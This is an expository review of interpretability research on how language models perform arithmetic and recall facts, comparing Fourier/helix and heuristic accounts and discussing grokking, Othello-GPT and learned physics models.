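Wen and colleagues found that vectors with the same sum in the current column lie along a continuous path, ordered by Φ. They propose that the model estimates Φ with random error and then in effect rounds the estimate down. If Φ is 0.97, a small overestimate turns a carry of 0 into 1 and makes the digit one too high. Mistakes should therefore be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare in between, which is what they observed. Probes could often recover the correct column sum and carry even when the model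 wrote the wrong digit, and the researchers used this to detect and correct some of its errors.

Both accounts predict difficulty with sums such as 147 + 255, where Φ is 1.02 for the first digit. They differ on cases such as Φ = 0.91 and Φ = 0.99. With one digit of lookahead, these two should be equally difficult because the next column sums to 9 in both, whereas a noisy estimate of Φ should fail more often at 0.99. The smooth ordering of the vectors favours the noisy estimate for Qwen3-4B. However, much of the evidence for that ordering comes from two-dimensional maps of the last layer, which don't show how earlier layers calculate Φ.

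## Are the heuristic and the Fourier accounts of addition rivals?

Nikankin et al. studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama models, and concluded that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied it in the first two models and in closely related Llama models, but concluded that language models use the Clock algorithm.

One of these accounts may be wrong, or both may be right about different parts of the calculation. For example, a model might add numbers represented as points on circles, then use heuristics to turn the sum into an answer. The accounts may also describe the same neurons at different levels. In that case, the heuristic labels would describe when each neuron responds, and the helix would be where the neuron gets its information.

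Neither group rules out the other's mechanism. Before the helix paper appeared, Nikankin and colleagues commented on Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2-XL, calling Fourier features "only a partial view" of arithmetic in language models. They add that models also use "heuristics relying on these features", which allows for neurons that read periodic information. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble". They also note that the published heuristic neurons from Llama 3 8B look different from the neurons they found in GPT-J.

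The two accounts of GPT-J concentrate on overlapping layers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristic neurons from layer 17 to the end of the model. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the helix for a + b is complete after layer 18, so most of the heuristic neurons should be in layers that mainly read a finished sum. Comparing the two lists of important neurons would be a simple check, but neither group reports doing it.

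### How a neuron can read a heuristic from a helix

Suppose the vector at the equals sign contains the helix for the sum s = a + b, including cos(2πs/10) and sin(2πs/10). A neuron's input is a weighted sum of such quantities. If the weights are cos(2π × 8/10) = 0.31 and sin(2π × 8/10) = −0.95, the input is

0.31 cos(2πs/10) − 0.95 sin(2πs/10) = cos(2π(s − 8)/10)

This wave equals 1 when s ends in 8, and at most 0.81 otherwise. The neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, can supply a threshold between those values. If the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, its activation is

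max(0, cos(2π(s − 8)/10) − 0.9)

which is 0.1 when s ends in 8 and 0 for every other sum. McCracken and colleagues use the same construction for modular addition, with a bias that leaves each neuron active on a single coset.

A longer wave gives a rule about size. The unit

max(0, cos(2π(s − 50)/100) − 0.59)

is active for sums from 36 to 64 and for no others below 100. If both units have output vectors that favour the matching answers, they are direct heuristics, and the matching procedure would label them as rules about the last digit and the range. The labels would be correct, even though both units read the same helix.

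The derivation requires more than a periodic pattern in the model's vectors. *Convergent Evolution* compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger wave at period 10, but a linear probe could identify the last digit from them no better than chance. This can happen because the average vectors for numbers ending in 7 and in 8 can differ even if the individual vectors are too scattered to separate. The last digit could be identified from the transformer's vectors, and from those of language models with up to 671 billion parameters. A neuron in such a model could therefore apply the threshold, but peaks in a Fourier spectrum are not enough to show this.

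### Rules that the helix does not supply

A neuron that reads only the helix cannot implement some heuristics, such as detecting multiples of 3. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at the sums 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, so only the line and the wave with period 100 can distinguish these sums. Any weighted combination of those two changes direction at most twice over this range, so the neuron can be active on at most two separate stretches. To detect multiples of 3, it would need to be active on four, at 0, 30, 60 and 90.

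This argument applies to GPT-J, where each neuron has a single input. Llama's neurons multiply two such inputs and can implement more complicated rules. A later layer could also build the rule from the outputs of several earlier neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues used categories for all four operations that include remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13. For addition, Arora and colleagues checked and found no clear neurons for 3, 7 or 9, which fits the helix better than the longer list of rules. But Nikankin and colleagues also found a neuron in the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B that is active for numbers near 17 and near 170. These numbers share their first two digits but are far apart on every circle of the helix. The neuron is evidence that the model has number features besides the helix, but not that it needs them for addition.

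### Sums that are 100 apart

The size unit would also be active for sums from 136 to 164, because a wave with period 100 has the same value at 50 and 150. A plain range rule has no reason to respond there. The line in the helix can remove the extra response if the neuron gives it a small negative weight:

max(0, cos(2π(s − 50)/100) − 0.59 − 0.005(s − 50))

This version is active from 34 to 63 and inactive around 150.

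| Sum | Last-digit unit | Size unit | Size unit with line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 48 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 58 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 68 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 148 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

A response near 150 would therefore favour the Fourier account, while no response there would fit either account. Neither group tested its neurons for this, but their published examples give some evidence, which is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found two relevant neurons in the last layer of Llama 3 8B. One responds to results in the 250s, and its top ten tokens include nothing from the 150s or 350s. The other responds to a tens digit of 6, and its top ten include 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. A wave with period 100 would also favour numbers 100 apart. If the wave is centred on 64.5 and the threshold is 0.95, the neuron is active exactly when the tens digit is 6.

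In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons with the largest direct effect on the logits typically raise and lower the scores of answers in a pattern that repeats as the answer increases. A period of 200 was surprisingly common. They suggest that it separates sums below 100 from larger ones, since a wave with that period changes sign when the sum increases by 100. So the model may use an extra wave where the example above uses the line.

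The closest thing to a direct test is the patching experiment by Feucht and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Range rules do not easily explain this error, because 14 and 114 are in different ranges, but waves with periods of 100 or less do not distinguish the two numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds when it counts months, since those sums are always small. The error shows that confusion between numbers 100 apart can arise in later layers, but not which neurons cause it.

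### Changing the shared sum

If later neurons all read one representation of a + b, changing that representation from 48 to 58 should change all their responses. Heuristics that work directly from a and b should keep supporting 48.

Feucht and colleagues tested this with distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a few directions in a vector that carry a chosen quantity, so that copying their values from one prompt into another changes the answer as expected. At the end of layer 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, copying the values of 16 directions out of 4,096 made the model give the other prompt's sum in 96.6% of test cases. Most of the layers where Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B come after this point, so heuristics that don't use the shared sum are unlikely to determine many answers.

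The result is weaker evidence that the shared sum consists only of waves. The search selects whichever directions change the answer most reliably, and those directions need not match the helix. When Feucht and colleagues changed the waves directly in questions about months, they had to exaggerate the waves. The intervention worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

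The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 connect the two accounts more directly. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced accuracy only to 86%. Most of the additional errors in that case involved two large numbers, perhaps because the 28 don't include some neurons with long periods.

Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Removing both in the months task moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. These neurons fit the definition of a modulo heuristic and are also part of a wave with period 2, so they are the best evidence that the two accounts can describe the same neurons at different levels. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also changed the shared sum and recorded how each later neuron responded,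 since so far they have tested that prediction only through the model's answers.

### Larger numbers

The accounts also predict different failures on numbers outside the familiar range. If the model uses separate heuristics, they should fail on different sums, so accuracy should vary irregularly from one sum to another. If all the neurons depend on one helix, they should fail together. For example, if the helix's waves continue correctly but its line does not, the last two digits should be right and the hundreds wrong.

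GPT-J's representation of numbers changes at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vectors' position along their direction of greatest variation changes almost linearly up to 99 and then jumps. GPT-J also scored 80.5% on additions with numbers below 100, but only 23% on those with numbers up to 300. The drop may reflect a failure beyond the range of the helix, but the prompts also differed, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report much better results after adding an instruction to output only a number. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of the drop comes from larger numbers. A fair test would use one prompt throughout and record whether wrong answers above 100 still have the correct last two digits.

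On questions about months, Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the sum was at most 12, but it was right only 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% of the time for sums from 25 to 36. The errors followed a regular pattern, but the model had often calculated the correct sum and failed to convert it into a month, so these errors are weak evidence about which account of addition is right.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

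More than one explanation may pass every such test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could calculate this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

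The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

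They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input had exactly the effect on the output that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of score for the shared sum, so a result near 100% supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

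Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

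These counts overstate the uncertainty about the algorithm, because they treat the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations. XOR also has only four input combinations, which constrain an explanation much less than 10,000 additions do. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more tasks, so the figures for XOR may not apply to them. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger models.

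Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they simplify the network in the same way. The heuristic account of addition labels neurons, while the helix account gives a formula for the vectors that neurons read, so the two need not conflict, and successful tests of one do not refute the other. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses "bag of heuristics" for a simplified account of a model's answers, and states that its methods do not identify a unique mechanism.

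Several valid explanations may also be acceptable if each one lets researchers predict and control the model well enough for its purpose. The heuristic labels may be enough to choose which neurons to remove to affect sums ending in 8. To predict whether a model will confuse 14 with 114, a researcher also needs to know whether those neurons take a periodic feature of the number as input.

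## How do language models recall facts?

A model that has never seen 36 + 59 can work out the answer from rules that also cover other sums, but most facts have no such rules. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett played baseball, so a model has to store the two facts separately. It can derive some facts from others, such as that a building in Rome is also in Italy, but it has to memorise some facts to start from. Researchers therefore study how a model finds the facts it has stored and combines them into an answer.

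Many researchers have looked for stored facts in the MLP layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews work that treats these layers as key-value memories, in which the input pattern that activates a neuron is the key and the neuron's output vector is the value.

### Three steps from subject to answer

Much later research starts from the account of factual recall that Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied GPT-J and a 48-layer GPT-2, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (who owns it), and the answer ("Apple") is an attribute of the subject. They describe recall in three steps.

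1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

For the first step, the researchers used the logit lens to convert the subject's vector into tokens and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers, nearly half appeared. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

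They tested the order of the steps with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another over several consecutive layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%.

The evidence for extraction is less complete. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute. But for the other 32% of prompts, no attention layer's output had the answer on top, and for 31% of prompts, the output of an MLP layer at the last position also had the answer on top.

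### Adding up votes for Italy

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that most attention heads are not very selective about which attributes they extract. If heads extracted only the requested attribute, recall would be a short procedure applied to a large store of facts. They studied mainly Pythia-2.8B (2023), using 106 prompts about ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split its contribution into parts from the subject and the relation. They found four mechanisms.

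| Mechanism | Main source | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Things associated with the subject, often whatever the question |
| Relation heads | The relation | Many answers of the right type, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both | Answers from both sets, especially the correct one |
| MLP layers at the last position | Not established | Many answers of the right type |

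Subject heads often supply irrelevant attributes. One raises the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The outputs of relation heads, by contrast, depend little on the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the five most important relation heads for sports with their outputs for a different athlete, the model did no worse on average.

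A simplified example merges the four mechanisms into two sets of votes. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Things linked to the Colosseum | Countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ruins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Albania | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Italy ties with Rome in one column and with Spain and Albania in the other, but it is the only candidate with votes in both. Its lead of 2 over Rome makes it about 7 times as probable. If the model doubles every vote, the lead grows to 4 and Italy becomes about 55 times as probable. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this is why a model can support so many wrong answers, as long as the right one ends up well ahead.

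The real model's ranking has the same pattern. For the Colosseum prompt, Italy ranked first in the whole vocabulary, Albania second and Rome third, with Egypt 14th, Greece 16th and "ancient" 34th. One mixed head shows the addition on a small scale. Its contribution from the word "Colosseum" was 0.960 for "Italy" and 0.954 for "Italian". The relation added 0.304 to "Italy" and 0.232 to "Italian", which widened the gap from 0.006 to about 0.08.

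The logits of any transformer are a sum, so Chughtai and colleagues need a stricter definition of an additive mechanism. Several components must each support the correct answer, they must favour clearly different sets of answers, and the correct answer must gain from the overlap even if some components rank another answer first. For example, a test for divisibility by 6 can use one circuit that adds 1 to the score if a number is divisible by 2, another that adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant that subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 have a positive total.

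All four mechanisms mattered in Pythia-2.8B. Among components that raised the correct answer's logit, subject heads supplied 18% of the increase, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. The researchers also measured how the loss changed when they removed each mechanism's direct effect on the logits. For questions about countries, the loss tripled when they removed the MLP layers' effect and rose about eightfold when they removed the relation heads' effect. Each mechanism's importance varied between relations. For questions about sports, removing the subject heads' effect increased the loss by only 17%.

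The claim that no single mechanism is enough to recall a fact is strongest for relation heads and MLP layers, because their contributions to the output barely depend on the subject. Some subject heads do rank the right answer first, and at least two gave "Italy" as their top token for the Colosseum. But a head that produces "Italy" for every question about the Colosseum is right only when the question is about its country.

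The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject or relation head if one source contributed more than ten times as much as the other, and they call such boundaries somewhat arbitrary. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a head that attended only to the relation still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Information about the athlete had already moved to the relation's tokens, and the difference disappeared when the researchers blocked that movement. They expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

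### An attempt to take the lookup apart

Both accounts rely on the assumption that early layers can turn a name into a set of attributes. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain this lookup neuron by neuron. They chose about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls each one's sport.

For athletes whose names have two tokens, five MLP layers were enough to look up the athlete's sport. These layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and a linear probe can read the sport from their output. This reduced network gave the correct sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

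A neuron that takes the sum of the first-name and last-name representations as direct input can't activate for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also activating for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Similarly, a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku can't identify the sum of two digits directly from those digits.

Two experiments gave evidence against the simplest hypothesis, in which each neuron recognises a small set of full names and writes everything the model knows about them. Each neuron would make some mistakes, but different neurons would make different ones, so the errors would mostly cancel. The same neurons should then matter for every fact about a person. But when the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another. The simple version of the hypothesis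 also assumes that the five layers work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did considerable damage.

The team also considered a two-stage process where the earlier layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and the later ones look up the code. Pure scrambling would give no clue to the sport, so a probe on the earlier layers should be right a third of the time, by chance. The probe was right about half the time on the name vectors alone, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. This rules out a clean division into two stages. A mixture of scrambling and lookup is still possible, but the team found that idea very hard to test.

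One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and ablating it raised the average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

Google DeepMind's team concluded that they had mostly failed in their main aim, and argued that a lookup table may have no simpler description. Recording which of three equally common sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes about 2,400 bits if the facts are unrelated, however a network stores them. By contrast, one short formula generates the whole table for addition modulo 113. An algorithm's intermediate results also have meanings, such as an angle or a carried digit, whereas the intermediate steps of a lookup need not mean anything. A table with one neuron per athlete would be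 long but readable, but it would use neurons so inefficiently that there is little reason to expect training to produce it.

This argument explains the failure but does not prove that the lookup is impossible to understand. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and 1,500 facts are too few to determine what every neuron does. The team recommended treating the early layers as a black box that produces attributes and studying how later layers use those attributes.

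### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some questions require a model to combine two stored facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might look up Dallas to get Texas, then use Texas to get Austin. It could also reach the answer by adding two separate contributions, one favoring words associated with Dallas and one favoring capitals, because Austin is both. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that this kind of addition might explain how models answer such questions in one forward pass.

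The attribution graph has a path for each of the two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital features together raise the logit of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital.

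They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so direct associations between "Dallas" and particular capitals would not explain the change. The model must have used the state as an intermediate result, so this part of its recall is a sequence of lookups.

The graph also has direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin, which skip Texas. This shortcut should still have favoured Austin after the swap, so the two-step path was evidently stronger, at least with the intervention the researchers used. Replacing Texas with a place other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues chose the example because their method worked on it, and say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the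 prompts they tried. The result shows that a model can chain facts within one forward pass, but not how often it does.

### Evidence from later models

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separate contributions to an answer, much as Pythia-2.8B does. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it has one path from his name to "basketball" and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they examined.

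The three-step account broadly holds, although where facts are stored seems to vary across models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated attention knockout on prompts in English and other languages. In both cases, blocking attention from the last position to the subject or the relation did the most damage in layers 10 to 20. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-based models, but Alibaba's Qwen models depend more on attention.

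Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used a linear probe to look for information about the relation in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They trained it on five examples of each of five relations and tested it on new sentences. The probe was right about 90% of the time when it could use the separate outputs of the attention heads, and about 65% of the time when it could use only the part of those outputs that came from the subject's last token. Chance was 20%. Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the answer from other tokens, as the additive account predicts. The probe doesn't show that the models use this information.

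Facts that change over time require a larger revision. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year affects the answer by two routes. The subject's tokens attend to the year in early and middle layers, so the subject's vector already depends on it. The last position also attends to the year directly, and late MLP layers turn that information into a preference for the right club.

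To test the route through the subject, the researchers copied the subject's vector from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with a second year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered the logit of the second year's answer, and barely changed the logits of the other candidates. Adding a general vector for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The model had therefore mostly adjusted its representation of the particular person or organisation.

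Niwa and colleagues found that the effects of the two routes add up and that the model uses both for most questions. This supports the additive account, but the MLP layers help to select between two clubs, which is more specific than their role in Pythia-2.8B, where they raised the logits of many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one. The subject route also depends on the year coming before the name in these prompts, because the subject's tokens cannot attend to later tokens.

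### How facts differ from sums

Recalling that the Colosseum is in Italy resembles computing 226 − 68 as the heuristic account describes it. In both, each of two conditions leaves several candidates, and the answer satisfies both conditions. Italy is a country and is linked to the Colosseum, while 158 ends in 8 and is between 150 and 180. The runners-up satisfy only one condition. Albania is a country and Rome is linked to the Colosseum, just as 148 ends in 8 and 157 is between 150 and 180.

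Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided the MLP weights of the 7B OLMo 2 model into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss on ordinary text changes when the weights move in a given direction. Components with low curvature matter little on average, but some inputs may depend on them heavily. Removing these components suppressed word-for-word recitation of training text and harmed arithmetic and fact recall. It had little effect on logical reasoning or on answering questions when the relevant text was supplied.

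Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and factual recall both rely on specialised, narrowly used parts of the weights. That would fit a bag of heuristics, but a compact algorithm could also fail in their experiment if it needs precise numbers. Logical reasoning may tolerate more error.

Factual recall differs from arithmetic mainly in how much a better description could simplify it. One formula might still cover thousands of arithmetic neurons, because a short rule generates every correct answer, but no such rule generates the sports of 1,500 athletes, even though a name's origin may offer a hint. A long description of factual recall may therefore reflect the facts themselves, so it is weaker evidence that a model lacks an organised method than a long description of arithmetic would be.

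A language model can still use a general method to retrieve facts when it doesn't use one to store them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) taught small language models the same new facts in the same sentences after two kinds of earlier training. One group had seen other facts only as plain statements, and the other had seen them in five forms. Both groups could complete a statement about a newly learned capital at least 98% of the time. When prompted for the capital in a list format instead, the first group was correct 0.2% of the time and the second 97%. The second group had apparently learned a way of retrieving facts that also worked for facts it had never seen in that format.

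## Why does training produce one algorithm in some networks and many heuristics in others?

The experiment with facts in list format suggests that earlier training can change how a model works as well as what it knows. The network that learned the Clock algorithm was trained differently in almost every respect from language models that do arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues showed their network the same pairs of numbers 40,000 times, with a strong penalty on large weights and no other task to learn. A language model meets sums scattered among recipes, news and computer code, sees most of them rarely, and has to predict all the other text too. Because all these conditions differ, comparing the two cases can't show which condition matters.

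### How the Clock replaces memorised answers

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to find out when the Clock replaces memorised answers in the modular addition network. Both are based on removing frequencies from the logits.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept. It falls as the Clock becomes able to produce the right answers on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should raise the loss only slightly. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorisation, and rises as it comes to depend on the Clock.

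| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The losses on training and unseen pairs hardly change for 8,000 passes, although the network gradually relies more on the Clock. The sudden improvement comes later, when training removes the memorised answers.

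Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. A network can always lower its training loss slightly by using larger weights to make its logits more extreme, but weight decay penalises this. If two mechanisms achieve the same training loss, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights. Memorisation has to store every training pair, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the size of the weights the Clock needs doesn't depend on the number of pairs. They present this as an intuitive explanation with only suggestive evidence, but the network's weights did shrink during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup.

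Without weight decay, the network never learned to handle unseen pairs. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, so it seems not to have built the Clock at all. The network did learn to handle unseen pairs when trained with dropout instead, which switches off random neurons during training. It did not when trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, possibly because that penalty discourages spreading the calculation over many neurons.

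Pearce and colleagues varied the conditions more widely, training over a thousand small networks on their task with strings of ones and zeros. Networks with too little weight decay kept memorising. More weight decay produced grokking, and still more made networks learn the general solution straight away, but with too much they learned nothing.

These experiments show when an algorithm replaces memorised answers, but not when it replaces heuristics. Modular addition has few simple heuristics. Modulo 113, for example, 60 + 60 is 7, so two large even numbers can have a small odd sum.

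### One board game, many rules

The board game Othello is an intermediate case. It is a single task with exact rules, but it has far too many possible games to memorise. This is one reason *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used it for Othello-GPT, a model with 25 million parameters. A legal move places a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The player then flips the discs in that line.

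Early evidence from probing and editing the network's internal board suggested that the network first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes succeeded only when they classified squares relative to the player to move, and had error rates above 20% when they classified them as black, white or empty. Part of the successful probes' accuracy is easy to achieve, because a probe can guess many squares without knowing which discs have flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore used a baseline that ignores flips, and found that the linear probe still closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

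*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post about an unfinished project, examined single neurons to find how the network works out the board, which a probe doesn't explain. One neuron in an early layer follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is the player's own disc, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only at that place on the board, whereas a general procedure would treat the same pattern alike everywhere.

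There is more evidence for the second step. An Othello board has 1,036 combinations of a square and a line of discs that make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected one or more of these patterns for a single square, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered about 75% of the patterns. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a 0.03% change for other squares. In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move.

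Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then removed the neurons for one pattern and checked positions where that pattern made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. Removing the neurons had a selective effect, but the network still gave the move some probability in most cases, so other mechanisms must contribute.

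A test of the first step supported the heuristic account less well. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* looked for neurons that follow rules about which discs to flip, then replaced the activations of all other neurons in a layer with their averages. The remaining neurons predicted flips no better than a layer with every neuron averaged, except in later layers where many neurons remained. The author calls this mild evidence against the heuristic account, but warns that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. The study also found more regular behaviour in the attention heads, which roughly copy each disc's colour from earlier moves and give more weight to recent ones.

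The evidence in the 2024 post does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules. It is good for legal moves but much weaker for the board. The number of neurons makes the second step look more disorganised than it is, because all 1,036 patterns can be generated from a one-sentence description of trapped lines.

The architecture may leave Othello-GPT little alternative to heuristics. A person can update the board after every move, but the network has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. If it works out the board after move 20 in a late layer, the early layers at move 21 can't use the result. Readers of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raised this point in the comments, and someone replied that a bag of heuristics is "a very reasonable approach" within those limits. Another comment suggests training the network for longer to see whether it groks.

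### A different law of gravity for each sample

A network can also predict its training data extremely well without using the law that generated them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them.

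They tested this by fine-tuning separate copies of the network on 100 small datasets, one copy per dataset. Each answer in these datasets depended on the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two situations alike when these quantities are similar. The copies often treated such situations differently, and they often treated situations alike even when the quantities differed.

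In a more specific test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the search found the correct law every time. The five formulas are evidence that the fine-tuned network had no single accurate law, but only weak evidence that it contained five laws, because a formula search can return almost anything when the predictions are poor.

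Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled move sequences at a time. They compared a transformer already trained on Othello with an untrained one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For giving the same label to sequences that led to the same board, the trained transformer scored 0.70, no better than the untrained one at 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, and a network never needs to distinguish these boards to predict legal moves.

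This result is compatible with the evidence from probes that Othello-GPT represents the board, because a network can use such a representation to choose moves without relying on it when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. The test is so far only indirect evidence about mechanisms, and Vafa and colleagues write only that the networks behave "as if" they had learned task-specific heuristics.

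In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. In the published network, the best linear fit from the token vectors to a coordinate explained only 86% of the coordinate's variance, too little for accurate distances.

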